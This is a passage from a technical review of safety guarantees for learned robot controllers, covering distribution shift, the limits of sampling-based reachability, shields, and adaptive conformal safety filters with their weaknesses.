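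The agent can itself cause a distribution shift. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) states that its guarantee applies to the distribution determined by the starting states and the policy that collected the data. A new task policy visits different states, even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same. People may also react to the robot. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which certifies a filter for robots that interact with other agents, states that its guarantee may fail if these interactions change the distribution. It suggests switching to a more conservative filter whenever the robot's estimates about the other agents are unreliable. This requires a way to detect when the estimates are unreliable and a second filter that is safe without using them.

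Even without a shift, a sample can miss rare outcomes. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a set that contains the next outcome with high probability may not be close to the set of all possible outcomes. The shields have a similar problem, because a transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any of them can have. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are known and that the environment doesn't change.

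Tangri and Calliess compensate for a poor simulator with real data from a policy that is already safe. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the filter while the robot is running. The method compares the learned safety value before each step with the updated value after the next observation, and uses the differences to set when the fallback policy takes over. For example, if the safety function predicts a margin of 0.5 m but the updated value is 0.2 m, that is evidence that its predictions need a larger buffer.

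The method requires neither advance knowledge of how conditions will change nor a perfect fallback policy. However, it only limits the average rate of actions that the learned function classifies as unsafe. Both values in the comparison come from that function. If it overestimates the margin by 0.3 m both before and after the step, the errors cancel and don't make the filter more cautious.
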